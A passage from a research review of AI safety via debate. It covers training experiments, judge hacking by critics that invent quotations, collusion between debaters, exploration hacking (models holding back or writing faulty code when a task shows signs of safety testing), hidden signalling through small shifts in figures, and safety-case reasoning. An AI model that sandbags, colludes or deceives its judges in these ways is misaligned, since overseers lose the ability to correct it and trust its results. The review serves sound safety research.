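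Experimenters also have to check that the model could have learned to answer correctly. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* re-examined a report that training on human feedback makes models more misleading. In the story-question part, the software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, so the model could learn to persuade but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. With a newer model and minor fixes, the hacking disappeared in the one setting the re-examination analysed. The Google DeepMind experiment avoids this objection because the run trained on correct answers shows that the model could improve.

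Besides wrong answers, Kenton and colleagues worry that training could teach a model bad habits. For example, a coding agent might discover that it can edit the tests that check its work. If training rewards this often enough, the agent could learn a general habit of ignoring what its user wants. Kenton and colleagues see preventing such habits as debate's main contribution to alignment, but their mathematics experiments did not measure whether debate prevents them.

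### Weaker judges and dishonest prompts

To see how much debate depends on the judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Judge hacking became faster, and adding a critic slowed it. Letting the proposer rebut the critique slowed it further and brought accuracy close to the ordinary judge's accuracy with a critique alone. Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge showed no advantage from a rebuttal.

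This result suggests that further turns help most when the judge has trouble deciding alone. It also shows why tests without training can miss the value of those turns. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals left the judge's performance almost unchanged, but they tested only finished models and did not conclude that rebuttals would be useless in training.

Although the scores improved, neither player learned to argue in the way the designers hoped. Against the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer's rebuttals used capital letters and accusations. However, the judge focused more on the mathematics when there was a rebuttal.

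In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to hide a subtle error in each solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it did so, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the remark that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". But the proposer was still rewarded for convincing the judge, and correct solutions were evidently easier to defend, so it learned to ignore the instruction. It reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with an ordinary prompt. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer learned to ignore the instruction after about 20% of the training steps, then began to hack the judge.

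The reward overrode a dishonest prompt, which is reassuring, but Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a dishonest tendency that a model has learned. The result also means that a model told to act as a test adversary will stop acting as one if training rewards it for something else. To train an adversary that keeps seeking wrong verdicts, the tester has to reward wrong verdicts.

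### When the critic hacks the judge

A critic can also learn tricks, such as writing the long critiques described earlier. In preliminary runs without a word limit, these critiques were so effective that accuracy collapsed.

Accuracy collapses because a proposer that always loses has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts a right answer in only 2% of votes and a wrong one in 1%. If the judge votes eight times independently, a right answer gets no accepting votes in 85% of cases, and a wrong one gets none in 92%. Most solutions then receive a reward of zero whether they are right or wrong, and random variation can easily hide the small difference in reward that remains.

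Kenton and colleagues therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to the text the judge would read, so the critic could still reason privately at any length. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

A short critique can be enough to expose some errors. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression subject to a condition, and reduced the problem to a cubic equation that had to have three positive roots. It then gave an answer based on a value for which the cubic has only one real root. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge rejected the solution.

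Other errors take longer to explain, and this experiment made the critic's task harder by asking the judge to decide only whether the final answer was right. Because a solution can contain a false step and still reach the right answer, the critic may have to show what the answer should have been, which can require solving the problem again within the limit. Kenton and colleagues expect that, at least with current models and protocols, critics will hack the judge unless designers restrict them. They would like a restriction with fewer drawbacks but have not found one.

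A smaller project in 2026 shows that answers can improve despite some critic hacking. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on school competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose, ending higher than in the run without a critic but lower than in the run rewarded for correct answers. In the four-turn version, however, the judge's verdicts became much worse after about 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

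The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the four-turn version, it often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers suggested penalising critiques that the proposer can expose as spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time. They did not know whether these changes would make the protocol robust or just lead to subtler tricks.

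Accuracy can rise under these conditions if the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones before the critic is trained, and 30% and 5% afterward. The judge now rejects most right answers, but being right still raises the proposer's chance of acceptance by 25 percentage points, compared with 30 before the training and only one in the collapsed case.

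Results from this project and the one at Google DeepMind both show that a critic can improve the proposer, but they differ on whether the judge's verdicts remain reliable. Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the starting model. The Qwen model had already nearly mastered its problems, and the researchers had limited the length of its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The critics also worked under different limits. The smaller project published results for a single random seed and had tuned its debate prompts more than its baseline prompts, so its accuracy gain is weaker evidence than the hacking in its transcripts. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, all of that project's methods performed about equally well.

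### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on story questions in prover-estimator debate, where the critic estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true. They started with two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and later tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Stronger models judged whether the sub-claims were true.

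The critic trained in every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to those judgments. The proposer trained in every fifth iteration and earned rewards for finding sub-claims where the critic was badly wrong and for reaching correct final answers. If training had followed the theory, the critic's estimates would have improved and the proposer would have learned to exploit the critic's remaining errors.

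Neither happened. The critic's accuracy stayed at around 60% and did not clearly rise. In a sample debate, its estimates were close to 50% at every level, even though it could read the story. The proposer's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the proposer's average reward was mostly negative. The KL divergence between the trained proposer and the original model stayed almost flat, which means training had barely changed the proposer.

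Guan and Hou conclude that the cause is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what a model can learn from this kind of training. But their results can't distinguish that explanation from simpler ones they also list, including small models, shallow debates and unreliable judgments of the sub-claims. The 8-billion-parameter model trained for only 120 iterations, which took four days.

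Guan and Hou also report in their abstract that the players learned to exploit the critic's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a proposer that hardly changed. The training setup failed before the proposer became a serious adversary, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol would stop a proposer that had learned to hide flaws. Guan and Hou did not build a test for that. They suggest training the critic alone until its estimates are reliable, and only then letting the proposer adapt to it.

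### Does the critic need training?

Two of the experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether training the critic is worthwhile. Arcadia Alignment found that a critic limited to ordinary critiques improved the proposer about as much as one that selected its most damaging critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary training runs with frozen critics did no better than runs without a critic, or did worse. They conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential.

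That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They mention the frozen critics in one sentence, without figures, and describe them only as critics used through an API. A frozen critic might have failed because it couldn't adapt, but it might also have been a poor match for the task or the judge. Arcadia Alignment's evidence is more detailed, but as noted earlier, it could have missed a benefit from a stronger critic.

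Both findings could be correct, because a fixed critic becomes less useful as the proposer adapts to it. Suppose a critic catches 90% of arithmetic errors but never notices when a solution leaves out a case. Of the proposer's first 100 wrong answers, 80 contain an arithmetic error and 20 leave out a case. Suppose also that each stage of training eliminates the errors the critic catches and leaves the others.

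| Stage | Arithmetic errors | Missing cases | Share of wrong answers the critic catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 72% |
| After one stage | 8 | 20 | 26% |
| After two stages | 0.8 | 20 | 3% |

The fixed critic is very useful at first but catches almost nothing by the end, although its ability hasn't changed. A critic that kept training could learn to look for missing cases. Best-of-N mostly measures the early part of this process, because it selects only from answers the model already writes. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may start to help only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one.

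The word "untrained" also refers to two different setups. Arcadia Alignment averaged 50 critiques from its ordinary critic, whereas each solution evaluated in Google DeepMind's training loop received only one. If the frozen critics also gave one critique per solution, they gave the proposer a much noisier reward than an average of 50 would have. Averaging 50 critiques in every training round might make a fixed critic more useful, but it would take far more compute.

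Whether the critic can reason privately may also matter. Arcadia Alignment turned off private reasoning to save money, so a critic often announced and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust it. Selecting among such critiques may help less than training a critic that can check its objections before writing them down.

In Google DeepMind's work, the same model played both roles, so practice at finding errors as the critic might also have made it better at solving problems, a benefit unrelated to debate. Kenton and colleagues mention the opposite risk, that the two roles interfere with each other's learning. Freezing the critic removes both effects as well as its ability to adapt, so comparing a frozen critic with a trained one doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

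A third experiment supports training the critic, but only where something can check its claims. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one thing that is probably wrong with an answer, such as a factual claim in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and an external tool checks it. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the fault is real and 0 otherwise, while the proposer gets 0 if the fault is real and 1 otherwise. An answer is entirely correct only if it passes every check, so a perfect critic would need to name only the possible fault most likely to be real.

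On eight-sentence biographies, the larger of two models reached a factual precision of 0.889 with this method, compared with 0.867 for a method that checks every fact. It also needed 5.7 times fewer checks. Trained critics did better than fixed ones. This critic can't win with forceful language or invented errors, because its rhetoric doesn't affect the tool's result. In debate with a fallible judge, by contrast, training a critic also makes it better at misleading the judge, which could cancel the benefit.

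An experimenter could settle the question by training the same proposer against three critics: a frozen copy of the starting model, a copy updated from time to time, and one that trains throughout. All three would need the same judge, word limit and number of critiques per solution, and none could share parameters with the proposer. If the frozen critic does as well as the others at first and then falls behind, the two findings are compatible. If it never falls behind, much of the critic's training is unnecessary.

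### Why training does not find the worst policy

Even a critic that trains throughout may not become the strongest possible critic, because training usually improves a player through small changes to what it already does. Training settles at a *local equilibrium*, where neither player can raise its own reward with a small change, though a very different strategy might do much better.

Suppose an adversary is rewarded whenever the judge accepts a false answer. It begins by skipping awkward steps in its arguments, which fools the judge 30% of the time. Convincing forged references would fool the judge 80% of the time, but the adversary's first forgeries are crude and succeed only 10% of the time, so training discourages forgery before the adversary gets good at it. Its success rate levels off at 30%, and a tester who sees the flat curve may conclude that the judge can't be fooled more often.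 Another run that happened to start with better forgeries might reach 80%.

Some strategies never appear during training. The smaller mathematics project ran 512 debates in each of 100 training steps, or 51,200 in total. An argument that the model writes once in a million attempts would have about a 5% chance of appearing in any of them. The model can still learn it if less effective versions of the argument are more common and also earn reward, because each improvement makes the next more likely. Without such versions, more training steps of the same kind may not help.

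A steady win rate doesn't prove that the players have reached even a local equilibrium, since both could be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues checked this by matching each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through and the critic at about 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling, where each new strategy beats the last but loses to an older one. But every opponent came from within 5% of the same point in the run, so the check shows only that the players had stopped making progress against opponents from nearby points in training. A critic from a separate run might still have beaten the proposer easily.

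The critic also practices only on its own proposer's answers. By the end of training, about three quarters of these were right, and the wrong ones were typical of that particular proposer. A critic from such a run may have little experience of carefully hidden errors. When the experimenters told the proposer to hide errors, it soon stopped doing so, so the critic had little time to learn from them. Good results between the two trained players are therefore weak evidence of how the critic would do against a new proposer that tries to deceive.

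The same limit applies to collusion. The two rewards always add up to 1, so two copies of a model that cared only about their combined reward would have no reason to oppose each other. But the training loop compares each critique with other critiques of the same solution, so a critic that lets an obvious error pass does worse than one that points it out. Kenton and colleagues say that this "locally precludes collusion", provided the models aren't already colluding when training begins. The comparison doesn't prevent collusion by a model that resists training and avoids trying the responses that would earn more.

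A tester can widen the search by freezing the finished judge and critic and training new proposers against them, rewarding each false answer the judge accepts. Starting from several models or prompts makes it less likely that every run settles on the same weak strategy. However, the frozen critic can't adapt to the new proposers, so their success may overstate how well they would do against a critic that was still training. Training the critic again and then retesting the proposers would show how much of their success depended on the critic being frozen.

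## Judging what a test result supports

Suppose a tester trains new proposers against a frozen judge and critic, and the best of them gets 2% of its false answers accepted. A developer deploying a model trained under the same protocol can't judge the risk from that figure alone. The risk also depends on which false answers were accepted, how much damage they could do in use, and whether the deployed model might search harder for such answers than the tester's proposers did. A *safety case* sets out this reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

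### A safety case built on debate

UK AISI sketched a safety case for debate in 2025. In the imagined setting, an AI company has an agent do AI research inside a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, let the agent work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. The main worry is sabotage, such as faked results. To prevent it, the company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it this way while it is in use.

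The argument needs four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate *global equilibrium*, where neither player could gain much by switching to any other policy, however different.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

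A tester can refute the claim that debate training reached equilibrium by freezing one player and training a test adversary that wins far more often than the original opponent did. An adversary that does no better is weaker evidence for the claim, because its training may have missed a better strategy.

The claim that equilibrium play is mostly correct depends on a proof about the debate protocol. Such proofs assume that people judge soundly, so UK AISI would also run trial debates on questions with known answers. A test adversary is probably most useful in these trials, where it can look for false claims that people reliably accept.

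Adversaries provide less evidence about the error rate during use. The evidence about that rate is mainly that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the agent.

To argue that a few errors are tolerable, UK AISI defines Z as the smallest number of bad actions that successful sabotage would take. People playing the attacker can try to succeed with as few as possible. If they succeed with seven, Z is at most seven, though six might also be enough.

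UK AISI doesn't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. The sketch also covers only low-stakes settings, because retraining comes too late when a single decision could be disastrous.

### Where 100 errors fall

The tolerable error rate depends on whether the errors are random or a model can choose where they occur. UK AISI notes in its research agenda that learning theory usually treats errors as random draws from ordinary questions, while the worst case for safety is a model that can control them.

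Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions and gets 0.1% of them, or 100, wrong. An error on most decisions costs $100, but an error on any of the 100 most important ones costs $1 million.

| | Errors scattered at random | Errors placed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors on important decisions | 0.1 | 100 |
| Average total loss | About $110,000 | $100 million |
| Chance of at least one important error | 9.5% | 100% |
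| Chance of at least five important errors | About 1 in 14 million | 100% |

An error rate of 0.1% is reassuring only when errors fall at random and no single error does much harm. Random errors are practically harmless if a catastrophe takes five important errors, but even random errors carry a 9.5% risk of catastrophe if it takes only one.

If a model chooses which decisions to get wrong, the developer needs its total number of errors to stay below Z. When Z is five, that allows at most four errors in 100,000 decisions. The developer would need about 60,000 test decisions with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.005%, and the result would apply only to the policy the tester ran.

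UK AISI also gives a limit on total loss. Let ρ be the greatest loss that one decision can cause, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and T the total number of decisions. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most:

ρk√T + ρεT

The term ρk√T covers mistakes that the model makes before retraining catches up, and it grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The term ρεT assumes that every remaining error causes the largest possible loss. In the example, it equals $1 million × 0.001 × 100,000, or $100 million, which is the loss from the model that chooses where to make its errors.

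A developer can reduce this figure without improving the model. If people made the 100 important decisions themselves, ρ would fall to $100 and the second term to about $10,000, wherever the errors occurred. However, the important decisions are difficult to recognise in advance.

Resetting the data centre similarly helps by limiting how many errors can combine. This limit has to hold within each run, because a model could meet an average limit across 100 runs while making all its errors in one. UK AISI adds that models must not coordinate across runs, and that copies of the same model might do so even without communicating.

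### Players that don't try to win

Kenton and colleagues write that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try as hard as they can to win. If the players share a goal that conflicts with the developer's, the proposer can give a false answer and the critic can raise a weak objection for the proposer to rebut. The judge may then trust the answer more than it would have without a critic.

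The proposed debate training loop discourages collusion only if the models aren't already colluding when it begins. The proposal is therefore to start debate training early, and to use debate to monitor a finished model only if it was trained this way. That seems sensible, but a developer would need separate evidence about whether the models were colluding at the start.

The judge could collude too. In UK AISI's sketch, an AI model imitates human judgment for most of the training, and it might help the players by misreporting what people would say. UK AISI suggests showing that the judge model can't deceive in this way, but doubts that this argument will work for very capable judges.

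A test that pits a dishonest proposer against a critic rewarded for winning doesn't show how the protocol would perform if the two colluded. A tester can add runs that reward both players for wrong verdicts. The protocol will probably do much worse in these runs, but the size of the drop shows how much its safety depends on the players competing.

### Withheld effort

A model that understands its training might avoid its best moves so that training doesn't reinforce them or change its behaviour. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. A critic could know the objection that defeats a false answer and never raise it. The training curve would then flatten as if the critic had no better objection. A test adversary trained from the same model could also hold back, and its poor results would make the protocol look safer than it is.

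Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models can resist training in this way if someone first teaches them to. They taught a 14-billion-parameter model to write subtly faulty code whenever a task contained a sign of safety testing. Its code passed about 20% of the checks on those tasks and about 65% on other tasks. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the missing ability in a lightly prepared version but not in a more heavily prepared one.

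The countermeasures worked better. A second model that read only the code and a short justification could tell deliberate failures from the honest failures of weaker models. Training the underperforming model to copy good solutions restored its ability within about 100 steps. These models were fairly easy to catch, though, because they reasoned openly about underperforming. And nobody may have good arguments for a model to copy in the debates that matter most.

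Jang and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in leading models without special training. It was rare when the instructions stated only that the models were in training. When 12 models found information about their training in files, a language-model classifier classified 18% to 23% of their responses as showing this behaviour. In many other responses, the models reasoned about the training but didn't act on it. Holding back occasionally would not defeat a long training run, so these results are more a warning about future models than evidence that current debate training has failed.

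The safety case needs an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the players aren't passing up large rewards. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* proposes freezing one player and training the other further against it. If the frozen player's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't passing up large rewards.

But the result means little if the player still in training is also holding back. Suppose a frozen proposer earns 0.70 on average and still earns 0.69 after its critic has trained another month. The proposer may be playing well, or the critic may still be hiding its best objections. Using a critic built from an unrelated model would make the second explanation less likely. UK AISI also suggests sampling many arguments from a trusted model to see whether better ones are easy to find, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to get a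 robust guarantee.

### Judges with predictable errors

Random mistakes by a judge tend to average out over a long training run, but mistakes that favour one kind of answer or argument don't. Language-model judges can be heavily biased in this way. In 14 of 20 settings that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting wrong answers.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could exploit people's predictable errors. Each of 369 people judged one debate about a detective story, in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device: anchoring the judge on early information, fallacious reasoning, jargon or extra length. On average, the devices moved judgments 8.6 percentage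 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four devices were similar, but the study had too few participants to establish an effect for any one of them.

The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the other, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Such filtering is appropriate for a worst-case test but mild, since a debater trained on people's verdicts could probably sway people more.

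The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so warning judges may help. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This large gap may reflect the difficulty of the stories rather than speaking order, because there were only four stories and each had a fixed order, so two of them may have been harder.

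Predictable errors also undermine repeated checking. In UK AISI's safety case, the company runs several debates on each finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If the judge has an independent 20% chance of missing a given false claim in each debate, the claim survives five debates about three times in 10,000. If the judge instead always misses the same fifth of false claims, five debates catch no more false claims than one debate would. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* applies the same reasoning to a whole safety assessment. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe may all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

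Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues had panels of language models discuss a debate before deciding. When the judges were alike, minorities that started with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern.

UK AISI has proposed changing the debate to allow for human error. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most 1% of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic may pick any class of questions that makes up no more than 1% of the total and replace the judge's answers to them. With perfect play, the proposer wins only if it has an argument that holds whichever class the critic picks. An argument that depends on one expert's opinion would probably fail, while one with several independent supports might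 hold.

The phrase "1% of questions" is the weak point because the error rate depends on which questions are counted. People may err on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but skilled debaters could steer nearly every debate toward those questions. A developer can instead measure the error rate on the questions that trained debaters actually ask, but has no particular reason to expect it to be as low as 1%. A reader raised the opposite problem, that all the questions about an obscure topic may fit within the 1%, so the critic could overrule everything relevant and defeat a true claim.

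One suggestion in the discussion was to measure the real error rate by comparing ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams that have more time. Another was to raise the assumed error rate until the system stops being useful, then lower it slightly. The second method would show how much error the protocol can tolerate and still be useful, but not how often people are wrong.

### From test tasks to real ones

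UK AISI warns that tasks with checkable answers may be unusually easy to oversee, so testing on them would miss failures that occur on harder work. Recchia and colleagues found a possible case when they reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight protocols had seemed effective. The good results probably came partly from the human evaluators knowing things that the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

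Transfer is uncertain even between related questions. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Kenton and colleagues have tested debate training only on competition mathematics. For tasks without clear answers, they suggest using a stronger judge in place of an answer key. This judge would be used only to score the results, not in training. It would reveal errors that only the weaker judge makes, but not errors that both judges share.

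A second option is to test an assumption behind the protocol instead of its verdicts. Prover-estimator debate, for example, needs arguments whose conclusions hold when people's judgments change slightly. A tester can make small changes to those judgments and see how often the conclusion changes. This requires no answer key, so the tester can use the kinds of questions the system will face in deployment.

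UK AISI also proposes a test in which one team trains a bad goal into a model by any method it likes, within a limit on computing power. A second team, which doesn't know what the first did, then applies the oversight method, and the score is how much of the bad behaviour remains. Because the first team knows what it planted, the testers have something definite to look for even in open-ended work. The oversight method may still fail on goals that arise in other ways, so testers should vary how the first team creates them.

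### Correct verdicts that serve another aim

A protocol could pass all these tests and still leave a model room to do harm, because the tests mostly check whether verdicts and answers are right. A September 2026 paper by Holland and colleagues showed that a debater can pass on extra information through tiny shifts in its figures. The paper also gives an everyday example, a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater correctly proves that it is, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict, but may also come to believe the claim about maintenance, which nobody examined.

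In the mathematical model, the information conveyed grows with the square of the shift and in proportion to the number of rounds. A shift half as large therefore needs four times as many rounds to convey as much. The check for persistent errors averages the deviations over a window of recent rounds. Making the window four times as long catches persistent shifts half as large, but gives the judge four times as many rounds to check. Since the check is designed to detect deviations in a consistent direction, a debater that alternated between shifting up and down could presumably avoid it.

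The same freedom exists across separate tasks. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) describe an AI adviser that suggests only sound experiments but never mentions a problem the researchers have overlooked. To make the adviser's choices less predictable, they propose a game in which a second player secretly labels some possible answers as bad. If the adviser gives one of those, the second player wins by producing an unlabelled answer that is about as good. The adviser's best strategy is to spread its choices over all the good answers, which makes it hard to favour a hidden aim consistently.

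A commenter objected that this might push even a well-behaved adviser to give harmful answers some of the time, and preferred training it to stay close to what a careful person would write. The authors replied that always being benign would already be close to the adviser's best strategy. They also described an experiment that would persuade them, which is to train a model to write insecure code and then see whether the game brings the rate of security flaws back to normal.

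As well as scoring each verdict separately, testers therefore need runs in which the adversary tries to influence something other than the verdict, such as what the judge believes afterwards or which flaws recur across a hundred accepted programs.

### What a worst-case test should report

A reader can't judge a worst-case result without knowing what the adversary was free to do and how hard it tried. Here is how a company might report an invented test of debate for reviewing changes to software:

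| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Set minimised over | Arguments of up to 400 words that a flawed change is safe, against one frozen critic, on 500 new changes with planted flaws |
| Adversary's goal | Get the judge to accept a flawed change, with no reward for making it reject a sound one |
| Access | The judge's scores during training, but not its instructions or the critic's private reasoning |
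| Optimisation budget | 2,000 training steps from each of three starting models |
| Result on misleading cases alone | The judge accepted 95 of the 500 flawed changes, or 19% |
| Effect of more search | The judge accepted 12% after 500 steps, 16% after 1,000 and 19% after 2,000 |

Reporting only the misleading cases prevents the sound ones from hiding failures, and a developer can use the stated set and access to judge which deployed models the test resembles. The test doesn't cover a model that could read the judge's instructions or collude with the critic. Since the result comes from a search that may have missed stronger adversaries, the best adversary within these limits could achieve at least roughly 19%.

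In this example, the judge was still accepting a larger share of flawed changes each time the adversary's training doubled. The company therefore has no basis for claiming that the rate would stay below 20%, even against the same kind of adversary with more training. If the rate had stayed at 19% from 1,000 steps onwards, the company would still need to show, for example with a planted weakness, that the search hadn't stalled.
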